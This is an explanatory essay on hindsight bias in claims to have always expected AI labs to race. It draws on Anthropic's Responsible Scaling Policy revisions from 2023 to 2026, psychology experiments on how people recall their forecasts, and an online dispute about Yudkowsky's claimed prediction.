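# Hindsight bias in claims to have expected AI labs to race

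## What the claim says, and what the labs did

Many people who debate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) say they always expected the leading AI companies, or "labs", to race one another. I.M.J. McInnis made such a claim in early 2026, just after Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdrew a promise to pause its work if its safety measures fell behind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy that had contained the promise, defended the decision in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). McInnis replied that he was not angry that the policy had been weakened, because this "was priced in". He also said it was completely obvious from the start that incentives would push Anthropic to give up such commitments.

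A claim of foresight is a statement, made after an event, that the speaker had expected it. McInnis's may accurately describe what he believed in 2023. But such claims can also come from hindsight bias, people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to overestimate how likely they had thought it was or how predictable it was. In either case, the wording is the same and the speaker may be sincere. A dated text, forecast or trade can help tell the two apart if others can verify its content and date without relying on anyone's memory. The record needed depends on what the speaker meant by "racing" and "expected".

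### What counts as racing

Racing means speeding up development, or weakening safety precautions, because a rival might otherwise get ahead. A person who expected rivalry, faster development or weaker precautions did not necessarily expect the other two.

The background condition is rivalry, in which two or more labs compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and each watches what the others do. Rivalry was easy to expect because firms in most industries compete. Many of those firms do so without becoming less safe.

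A lab accelerates when it trains or releases a system sooner than it would have without rivals. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done without them, so many releases close together are only suggestive evidence of acceleration. A lab may also release a product quickly because the product is ready.

A lab can weaken its precautions by shortening a test, loosening a safeguard or withdrawing a promise. This counts as racing only if the lab does it because of a rival. The motive is the part of the definition that matters most in arguments about Anthropic, and the hardest to establish from outside, because companies usually have several reasons for what they do and choose which ones to publish.

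### The conduct at issue, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine the next day. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude. The timing of these launches fits well with the idea that rivalry made the labs move faster, but the timing alone does not show that any lab dropped a precaution to meet a launch date.

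Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), issued on 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). Each level specified the security and deployment measures the company would need for models with certain capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone planning a catastrophic attack. Anthropic committed to pausing scaling, delaying release, or both if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. It expected the requirements of the next level, ASL-3, to become difficult and binding within a year or two.

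The first version of the policy also dealt with rivals. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic ruled out using other companies' language models as the baseline for judging the danger of its own, because a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make the same risk acceptable from Claude. It committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary commercial competitor would not fit that description. Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it expected most amendments to be incremental.

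Anthropic publicly emphasized the commitment to pause. On the day it released the policy, the company explained that the system implicitly required temporary pauses in training (Anthropic, 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP and said it was adopting the protocols unilaterally.

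Well before 2026, Anthropic had changed how its policy treated rivals. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the second version, from October 2024, broadened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government for regulation. From that point, a commercial rival's actions could, on paper, release Anthropic from its promise. Yet in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from March 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

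In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for some models. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote in the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threats it had designed the standard for did not require that protection. It did not mention rivals in this explanation. A critic may still suspect that they influenced the decision, but without separate evidence of that, the amendment counts as a weaker precaution and not as racing.

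Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite of the earlier policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the company's own plans, which Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It also replaced its unilateral commitment to a higher standard of security against theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) by states with an industry-wide recommendation. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had in place.

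Anthropic's main reason, stated in the policy, was a collective action problem in which the level of risk depends on what all developers do, and one developer's restraint may achieve little or even do harm. It argued that if a careful lab stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic granted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

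In its announcement Anthropic (2026) listed three pressures that had combined against the old policy:

- Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left the company with a weak public case for joint action.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The higher safety levels made demands that a single company would find very hard to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged security against the most capable states to be "currently not possible".

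Karnofsky described the revision mainly as a repair of design flaws. Under the old rules, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so staff felt great pressure to find that it had not. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without a pause that might last for years. He wrote that some companies not far behind would treat such a pause as an opportunity.

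By Anthropic's own account, version 3.0 meets the definition of racing at least in part, because the company withdrew a promised precaution and the prospect of falling behind was among its reasons. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before the promise had forced a pause. The publication of version 3.0 therefore did not confirm a 2023 prediction that Anthropic would train a model past a threshold without the required safeguards.

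A narrower commitment also remains. Under version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The obligation lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The claim "Anthropic dropped its pause commitment" is therefore accurate for the general commitment but not for this narrower one.

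Some of what the labs did in these years fits poorly with a simple prediction of racing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of the first RSP, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Some labs also halted part of their training in the summer of 2026. Anyone who claims to have expected "racing" without qualification has to account for these events as well as the ones that fit the prediction.

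### Four meanings of "I always expected it"

The word "expected" is as vague as "racing". A person who says in 2026 "I always expected this" may be looking back on any of four states of mind. The table gives each as the person might have expressed it in September 2023, when the first RSP appeared.

| State of mind | How it might have sounded in September 2023 | What would have counted against it |
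|---|---|---|
| Fear | "I am afraid that Anthropic will drop this promise." | Nothing. A fear can be reasonable even if the event never comes. |
| Possibility | "Anthropic might drop this promise." | Nothing. A promise kept for ten years is compatible with "might". |
| Likelihood | "Anthropic will probably drop this promise once it becomes costly." | Anthropic keeping the promise at a high cost. |
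| Dated prediction | "Anthropic will remove the commitment to pause before the end of 2026." | The commitment still standing on 1 January 2027. |

Only statements of likelihood and dated predictions can be graded as forecasts, because only they could have counted against the speaker if events had gone differently.

Fear is easy to mistake for a forecast. How much people fear an event depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is, which is why householders insure against fires they don't expect to have. Somebody who gave racing a probability of 10% in 2023, and thought it could end in catastrophe, had good reason to worry about it constantly. That person can truthfully say in 2026 "I worried about this for years", but the worry doesn't show whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%.

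Statements of likelihood are better but still imprecise. "Probably" can mean anything from slightly more than even odds to near certainty, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether 60% or 95% was the better figure. A dated prediction that names a lab and an act is much easier to check. "The labs will race" covers several companies and many kinds of act, so it is easier for some event to fit.

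Real claims seldom fit into one row. Williams and Freund wrote that the loss of the commitment concerned them less than it concerned others, partly because "we already thought it was unlikely Anthropic would actually pause". This states a likelihood about one company, without a date or figure, and it is about pausing, which is not quite the same as rewriting the policy. A person could have doubted in 2023 that Anthropic would ever pause because they trusted the company's safeguards to keep up with its models. McInnis's "obvious" implies a very high probability, again without a date. A reader would need an earlier, more exact written statement to credit these writers with a forecast, though none of this suggests that they misremember what they thought. People still dispute who wrote such a statement about the RSP.

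### What "priced in" implies

The phrase "priced in" comes from financial markets. If traders expect a company to announce a loss, its share price falls before the announcement and moves little after it. Similarly, a person has priced in an event if they had already given it a high probability, so their beliefs change only slightly when it happens.

A calculation with invented figures makes the implication clearer. The "yielding" view of Anthropic is that it drops its commitments when they put it at a disadvantage to rivals, and the "steadfast" view is that it mostly keeps them. Suppose two observers agree that the commitment to pause had a 90% chance of being gone by early 2026 if the company is yielding, and a 20% chance if it is steadfast. They differ only in the probability they gave the yielding view in 2023, which was 90% for the cynic and 30% for the optimist.

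For the cynic, the overall chance of removal was 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%. After the removal, the cynic's confidence in the yielding view should have risen from 90% to 0.81 / 0.83, or about 98%, a gain of about 8 points. For the optimist, the chance of removal was 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. The optimist's confidence in the yielding view should have risen from 30% to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%, a gain of about 36 points and more than four times the cynic's.

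By the same calculation, if Anthropic had kept the commitment, the cynic's confidence should have fallen from 90% to about 53%. Anyone who had really expected the removal would therefore have had to revise their view a lot. Someone whose confidence would not have changed, because they thought the company was bound to give way later, did not specifically expect the removal in early 2026.

Karnofsky recalls that the first RSP appeared in 2023, when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. Prominent scientists had recently begun to warn of catastrophic risk, and a British summit on AI safety and a US executive order were about to follow. He argues that extrapolating from that year would have produced a very different picture of 2026. Karnofsky led the policy change, so he has an interest in presenting the old policy as reasonable for its time. But the events he lists did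 happen, and they count against the idea that the removal was obviously coming from the first day, though not against the idea that a well-informed person could have thought it likely.

The difference between the cynic and the optimist matters in practice, because Anthropic and its competitors still publish safety plans, and outsiders have to decide how far to rely on them. Someone who expected the labs' conduct can keep using the same model of the labs, but someone who did not should revise theirs before judging the next promise. People who wrongly believe they expected it will see no need to revise anything, and will judge the next promise with the same mistaken model.

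## Experiments on how people remember their own predictions

Psychologists have studied hindsight bias since the 1970s, mostly with two experimental designs. The memory design tests how accurately people report their earlier judgments, as in "In 2023 I gave Anthropic's pause commitment an 80% chance of being dropped." The hypothetical design tests claims about judgments people may never have made, as in "If you had asked me in 2023, I would have said 80%."

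### The memory design

In a memory design, participants make a forecast, learn what happened, and then try to recall their forecast, which the researchers have on record. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) applied this design to US President Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, they asked students at two Israeli universities to give a probability between 0 and 100% for each of 15 possible outcomes per trip. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme.

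The students did not know there would be a second round. They received the same list again with the outcomes in a different order, some after two weeks and others after three to six months. The researchers asked them to give the same probabilities as before or, if they had forgotten, the ones they would have given on the eve of the trip. Each student then marked which events they believed had happened.

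About three-quarters of the students mostly erred upwards on events they believed had happened, recalling higher probabilities than they had given. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly erred downwards, close to what random mistakes would produce. The upward error was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

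Those percentages are shares of people. To measure how far memories moved, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical recollection at each level of original forecast. On those lines, students who had forecast 30% remembered about 65% if they believed the event had happened and about 26% if they believed it had not. The line for events they believed had happened is also rather flat, with original forecasts of 30% and 70% remembered as about 65% and 80%. A person's memory of having given a high probability is therefore weak evidence that the original was high.

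These figures are rough. Some points on the line are based on five or fewer answers, and only 53% of the students who made forecasts were in class for the second round, though the researchers reached some of the others by post. Imprecise memory also makes people recall low forecasts as higher and high forecasts as lower, whatever the outcome. Across all events, students remembered a forecast of 30% as about 36%, so this effect explains only a small part of the rise to 65%.

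Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had missed the first round and so had never stated a forecast. Measured against their classmates' typical forecasts, these students' reconstructions leaned towards the outcome about as much as the recollections of students who had made forecasts, so having stated a forecast did not noticeably reduce the bias.

### The hypothetical design

In a hypothetical design, one group judges how likely an outcome is without knowing what happened, while another group learns the outcome and says what it would have thought without that knowledge. Neither group has to remember an earlier prediction. Fischhoff (2003) describes how he arrived at this design in two steps in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper.

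He first gave students a passage of about 150 words on a little-known event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage mentioned facts that favoured each side. One group of 20 students read only this. Four other groups of 20 read the same passage with a final sentence that presented one of four outcomes as the true one. Each group read a different outcome, so three of them received false information. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

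Students who had read that the British won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2% on average, compared with 33.8% among those who had read no outcome. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with a riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

This first experiment does not show that anyone misjudged their own foresight, because the students could use what they had just learned. In the second, 80 other students read the passages with an outcome attached and were asked to answer as if they didn't know it. On average, they gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who had never seen one, so they had not fully set it aside.

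Popular accounts of hindsight bias often use the Gurkha passage as their example, but its results were much weaker in this second experiment than in the first. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that students gave each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment 1: no outcome reported | Experiment 1: this outcome reported | Experiment 2: comparison group, no outcome reported | Experiment 2: this outcome reported, to be ignored |
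|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Stalemate with peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

The average in the second experiment came mostly from the other three passages. Fischhoff attributed the weaker Gurkha result to sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 students in each group.

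He also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 among students who had read of a British victory and about 4.2 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory or of no outcome. Similarly, someone who rereads Anthropic's 2023 policy today may see the clause that let the board amend it and the exception for emergencies as obvious signs of what was coming, though a reader in 2023 could reasonably have passed over both.

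In a third experiment, students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. They also overestimated those students' foresight, by 8.7 points on average. People who call an outcome "obvious from the start" are making a similar claim about other people's foresight, since they imply that everyone else should have seen it coming.

### Memory, foreseeability and inevitability

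Researchers now separate three components of hindsight bias. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) measured all three in the same people. The memory component is a shift in the recalled forecast towards the outcome. Foreseeability is the feeling that one saw the outcome coming, and inevitability is the impression that it had to happen. In an argument about AI labs, someone might express the three as "I said they would race", "I could see it coming" and "the incentives left them no choice". A person can sincerely say the last about an event that surprised them.

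Groß and Bayen played recordings of 16 everyday situations to 46 younger and 45 older adults, with average ages of 22 and 73. The participants rated on scales from 0 to 100 how well they expected each situation to turn out, how foreseeable the outcome was, and how far circumstances had already settled it. Ten to fifteen minutes later they heard the situation again, this time with a good or bad ending. They then gave the last two ratings again and tried to recall their original expectation.

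On average, participants remembered their expectations as 7.2 points closer to the ending than they had been. But they found the endings less predictable than before, with foreseeability falling by 12.6 points and inevitability by 8.5. The memory shift was larger in older adults, but the two age groups did not differ on foreseeability or inevitability.

Participants' sense that the outcome was foreseeable and inevitable fell more after bad endings than after good ones. Self-protection may explain this, since people who could have prevented a bad result may prefer to believe that nobody could have seen it coming. Groß and Bayen cite earlier research in which laid-off factory workers showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who kept their jobs. But their own participants had mostly expected things to go well, so the bad endings may simply have surprised them.

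How inevitable an event seems also depends on whether people have an explanation for it. Groß and Bayen gave their participants none, and they think this may be why the participants found the endings less inevitable. If they are right, Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 should seem more inevitable to people who read the announcement, which included the company's reasons, than to people who heard only that the policy had changed. Self-protection might also affect some speakers more than others, since someone who had publicly vouched for the old policy would have a reason to call its end unforeseeable and a long-standing critic would not.

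### The size of the effect and the replications

In *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the field's first three decades, Blank, Musch and Pohl counted more than 150 articles and chapters and two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled 122 studies in 1991 and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Guilbault and three colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found a mean d of .39, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A correlation of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35, so the two results are fairly close.

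If answers follow a bell curve, a d of .39 means that about 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. If knowing the outcome had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have produced conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a mean d of .60, larger than the average in either meta-analysis. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and found a mean d of .40. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, preregistered their replication, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Their preprint reports no significant difference among 431 Brazilians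 between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a d of .12. This estimate needs some caution because the printed confidence interval, .07 to .37, is not centered on .12 and excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with the null result.

An online atlas of replications records a second failure to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 study, by Pinto in 2024. A sentence the atlas quotes from Pinto is almost identical to one in the abstract by Seda and colleagues, and both projects examined depressive symptoms. The two entries may describe the same data, in which case they would count as one failure against one success.

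Several differences could produce such a conflict. The choice of passage matters a great deal. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the average shift was about 1 point for the Gurkhas and about 14 for one of the therapy patients. A passage may also work differently in translation, or depending on how remote colonial India is to its readers. Sample size could contribute too. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly over five groups, as in the original Gurkha comparison, each group had about 86 people, and a comparison of two such groups would miss a true effect of .39 roughly one time in four. Chance could explain one missed effect more easily than it could explain a pooled effect of only .12.

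Participants may also interpret the instruction to ignore the outcome in different ways. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, suggest that people who see the outcome on the page assume the experimenter wants them to take it into account. They asked 90 people for repeated judgments of the same scenarios. On the first judgment, participants rated the actual outcome at 58.9% if the page showed it and 49.8% if it did not. When those who had seen it then judged the same scenario from a page without it, their average fell to 49.2%, although they still knew the outcome.

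The conflict between these replications concerns the hypothetical design. It has little effect on the evidence about recalled forecasts, which is the most directly relevant to a person who says they remember making a prediction.

### Expert forecasters and attempts to reduce the bias

Students recalling classroom exercises differ greatly from professionals recalling forecasts in their own field, and the political psychologist Philip Tetlock studied professionals. According to *Experts Reluctant to Admit They Were Wrong*, a short report on his research, he asked experts in the media, government and universities to predict political developments, and interviewed them again once the outcomes were known. In 1988, for example, he asked about the fate of the Soviet Union. Many of the experts whose predictions had failed said that they had been "almost" right.

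*Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, reports that the experts routinely remembered being more confident in the actual outcome than their recorded answers showed. Some became defensive when Tetlock's researchers pointed this out. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on the book, reports less hindsight bias among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many different ideas, than among those he called "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

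Writing a forecast down does not necessarily make the forecaster remember it better, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students showed. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) looked at this among scientists. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the team asked 351 researchers presenting conference posters how expected their results had been. The answers were unrelated to whether the researchers had preregistered the work (r = −.01). This was a survey, not an experiment, and it measured how expected the results seemed but did not check recalled predictions against the originals. It does not support the idea that preregistration alone cures hindsight bias, and Blank and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is.

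In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that telling people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective "might help". One way to try this is to consider other outcomes. In his 1975 paper, Fischhoff suggested that people who know an outcome trace events backwards from it and lose sight of the points where things could have gone differently, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit misses the wrong turnings. Someone who wants to recover their 2023 view could therefore describe in detail how Anthropic might have kept its promise, for example because regulation arrived in time. The reasoning is sensible, but the method may not work.

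The timing of such an effort may matter. Salmen and colleagues questioned 64 of their participants again after about two weeks, without showing them the outcome. Those who had seen the outcome when they made their last judgment still rated it at 63.2%, compared with 54.2% for those who had not. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a person who publishes a claim of foresight soon after an event may later remember the claim instead of what they originally believed.

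In that study, participants who said they remembered their earlier responses exactly gave the actual outcome higher probabilities than those who only recognised the scenario. Some of them may have been remembering correctly, since they had given some of those earlier responses when they already knew the outcome. Even so, people who vividly remember having thought something likely can be remembering what they thought after the event.

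### Fischhoff's argument about learning

Learning an outcome can reasonably change a person's view of how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the next ball seems equally likely to be either colour. If it is blue, an observer has some reason to think that the urn contains more blue balls, and that blue was already the more likely draw. The observer is mistaken only in claiming to have thought so before the draw. Similarly, a person may have good grounds to conclude in 2026 that Anthropic's promise was always fragile, even if they did not believe so in 2023.

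The mistake matters because people use surprises to find out that their understanding is poor. By the students' own account, 10% of the events they had originally called impossible happened on Nixon's trips, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened, so they could no longer tell that they had been surprised fairly often.

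Fischhoff and Beyth consider a person who gives an event a 30% chance and, after it happens, recalls having said 50%. This person may decide that they more or less knew it would happen, and that next time they will prepare better for anything they put at 50%. But the next event of the same kind will again look like a 30% chance to them, so they will again be unprepared. If they had remembered their prediction accurately, they would have learned that their information was poor and that they should allow for events they think unlikely.

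Fischhoff argued in the 1975 paper that people test their beliefs against what happens, and that if they underestimate how much the past surprised them, the tests are too easy and they keep their beliefs. His 2025 reflection describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". He also thought hindsight was unfair to decision makers, because an outcome that looks predictable afterwards makes those who failed to prepare for it look incompetent.

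Fischhoff and Beyth presented the effect on later forecasts only as reasonable speculation. There is also evidence that hindsight bias can accompany learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of research by Groß and colleagues, reports that in the original study the bias appeared together with better estimates of new objects of the same kind. On this view, people misremember their old answer partly because they have replaced it with a better one. Both accounts can be right, because people can learn more about a subject without learning how reliable their forecasts about it have been. A person could understand AI companies much better in 2026 than in 2023 and still greatly overrate how well they understood them in 2023.

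Collins reports that when a result surprised Tetlock's experts, the foxes among them changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, and the hedgehogs by about 19%. In the earlier example, the optimist's confidence that Anthropic yields to rivals should have risen by 36 points. It would have risen by about 21 points at the foxes' rate and 7 at the hedgehogs'.

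### Why averages cannot settle an individual case

None of the experiments described here tested people who forecast the development of AI. In his 2025 reflection, Fischhoff lists fields in which researchers have found hindsight bias to be a practical problem, including clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation, law, history and safety engineering, but not AI forecasting. Tetlock's political experts are probably the closest comparison, because they also had reputations to protect and forecast complicated events over several years. It would be surprising if people who write about AI did not show the bias, but its strength among them is unknown.

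Even an accurate average for hindsight bias would not show whether a particular person had misremembered a particular prediction. In *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked 24 people to predict the vote shares in six mayoral elections in Taiwan and to recall their predictions five to ten weeks after the vote. The researchers report that 88% of participants showed hindsight bias, meaning that 21 of the 24 recalled at least one prediction as closer to the result than it had been. But this happened for only 38% of the predictions, and only one person showed the bias in all six elections.

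Unlike these researchers, someone who hears a person say they always expected the labs to race has no original answer to check the claim against. The experiments give the listener good reason to trust the recollection less, especially after several years, but they cannot show that a particular speaker misremembers. Some people who say they expected a race will be remembering correctly.

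## Recollections and witnesses offered after the event

People who say they always expected the labs to race can sometimes name somebody who heard them say so, or find an older text containing a similar prediction. This support is usually weaker than a forecast researchers have on file, but it can still be substantial evidence. Two online disputes, one about Anthropic's policy change and one about the commercial release of AI, help show how much weight it deserves.

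### Whether Yudkowsky had called the policy empty

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, he wrote on social media that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy at all. He asked readers only to update their beliefs and stop being surprised that he was "right to call it empty".

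The claim that Yudkowsky called the policy empty is about both what he believed and what he said. Readers who never heard him say it have little reason to revise their view of his foresight. "Empty" also doesn't necessarily mean that he expected racing. A policy can be empty because its wording allows anything, because the company never meant to keep it, or because rivals will make it too hard to keep. Only the last of these is a prediction of racing. Ruben Bloom, another critic of Anthropic, was more specific. He wrote that he had predicted years earlier that competitive pressure would erode the commitments.

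The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the policy change in a post of 1 April 2026, and argued that people who had said such commitments wouldn't hold deserved credit for it. In the comments, a sceptical reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the RSP empty in advance. The sceptic had looked for a source, with the help of AI search tools, and had found no text that did so. The search did turn up related passages, including these:

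- A passage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, about executives who believe that they have the best chance of making AI go well and so must get there first. The sceptic replied that an incentive to break ranks is not a prediction that everyone will.
- A post in which Yudkowsky called failing to test an AI continuously as it grows a relatively undignified way to die, and asked whether any lab besides Anthropic would take up the challenge. The sceptic read this as saying that such policies are insufficient, which is different from empty. A vegan diet is insufficient to end animal suffering, but it still does something.
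- Remarks by Yudkowsky on Anthropic's safety research, in which he said that the company's management plays clever public relations games. The sceptic noted that he had not said this of the RSP in particular.
- MIRI's newsletter of April 2024, which mentioned plans to examine the limitations of RSPs, and two later MIRI papers on why tests of AI models cannot prove that the models are safe.

The sceptic concluded that Yudkowsky's claim was probably "a retrodiction masquerading as a prediction", meaning an explanation fitted to the outcome after it was known. The sceptic promised to retract this if anyone posted a link to an earlier statement. Nobody posted one in the exchange that followed.

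The failed search is some evidence against the claim. Yudkowsky writes a great deal in public and seldom hides a low opinion, so a written dismissal of the RSP would have been in character. But old social media posts are hard to search, and he may have thought the policy too unimportant to write about. The search therefore gives readers a reason to withhold credit for the prediction, but it is much weaker evidence that he made it up afterwards.

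Another commenter then offered to be a witness and recalled a long conversation with Yudkowsky and Anthropic staff at LessOnline, a 2024 gathering of bloggers and forum users, in which Yudkowsky "pretty clearly made a bunch of predictions of this kind". The commenter thought many others could confirm this, and later said that more than 30 people had been in the room.

The sceptic objected that the witness had a conflict of interest, that the conversation was two years old, that nobody had reported Yudkowsky's exact prediction or how confident he was, and that nobody had listed his other predictions from the same occasion. The witness found these objections strange, because saying something loudly to a room of 30 people is about as close as most people get to making a public prediction. A rule that counts only written predictions would also favour people who post a lot over people who mostly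 talk.

The sceptic and the witness came close to agreeing once the sceptic separated two claims. The sceptic will take Yudkowsky's word that he never believed in the RSP, because most beliefs go unstated and it is polite to accept what people say about their own past. But if Yudkowsky is asking for status and trust as a forecaster, the sceptic wants clear predictions made in advance, preferably in writing. The sceptic accepted that people who were present and remember the prediction should update, and promised to update too if several of them published what they remembered. The witness agreed that their testimony alone was not much evidence.

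This division seems right, but it makes the LessOnline conversation weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's supporters might hope. If he made the predictions there, they came well over a year before version 3.0 and would count as foresight. But the first RSP came out in 2023, and a conversation in 2024 can't show what he thought of it when it was released. "Predictions of this kind" could also mean that Anthropic would rewrite the policy, that it would never pause, or that no voluntary commitment would survive competition. By October 2026, only the first of these had clearly come true.

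### What would make the testimony strong

Thirty witnesses can be much better evidence than one, but only if they remember independently. Suppose an attendee has a 90% chance of reporting the prediction if Yudkowsky made it, and a 30% chance if he did not. The second figure is well above zero because witnesses have hindsight bias too. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of three, meaning it is three times as probable if he made the prediction as if he did not.

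Someone who started at even odds should move to 75% after one report and to about 96% (27 to 1) after three independent reports. But if the three attendees had read the same comment thread before anyone asked them, the second and third reports might add almost no evidence.

Testimony from attendees who remember no such prediction is also evidence. With the same invented figures, an attendee has a 10% chance of giving that answer if Yudkowsky made the prediction and a 70% chance if he did not, so one such answer would outweigh one confirmation. The real figures would count less against Yudkowsky, because people at a gathering wander off and miss things. Still, anyone who collects testimony should publish these answers alongside the confirmations.

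A careful inquirer would contact attendees separately and ask what they remember Yudkowsky saying about Anthropic. Asking "Did he predict that Anthropic would drop its pause commitment?" would give them the answer. The inquirer would then try to establish three more things:

- The wording matters because "they won't keep this" and "they won't keep this if a rival gets ahead" are different predictions.
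- Stated confidence matters because a remark that something might happen fits any outcome.
- Failed predictions from the same conversation matter because somebody who makes 20 gloomy predictions in an evening will probably get a few right.

It would also help to ask whether anyone sent a message or took notes that evening. A 2024 note reading "Eliezer thinks they'll drop the RSP" would be a dated record, even though he didn't write it.

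The best witnesses would be the Anthropic employees, who have no obvious reason to flatter one of their company's harshest critics. A related dispute shows how useful such witnesses can be. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement and said he had been among those at fault. His admission doesn't confirm each of Habryka's conversations, but it makes the general account much easier to believe than a critic's memory alone would.

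### The request for "receipts"

Commenters in the thread also discussed Anthropic's statement that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it anticipated. One summarised the history as Anthropic writing ambiguous criteria, people complaining about them, and Anthropic telling those people not to worry. Another asked for links to such complaints from the time. This second commenter especially wanted examples of people who had proposed clearer criteria that still looked good in hindsight, or who had predicted that Anthropic would lose the ability to rule a danger out long before it could confirm one. The commenter knew of nobody who had done either, and thought that good criteria had been very hard to write.

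The summary's author replied that they had thought it in their head. They could not recall any specific public comments but were sure somebody had made one. They added that proposing safe criteria was the job of the people building the technology. This view of responsibility is reasonable, but it doesn't help to establish what anyone foresaw.

Another reply pointed to notes on a conversation among Anthropic's leaders. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in the conversation that tests and thresholds had been surprisingly hard to work out, and that there was a wide range in which nobody could tell whether a model was safe. His account confirms the ambiguity, but he called the difficulty surprising, so he was not claiming to have foreseen it.

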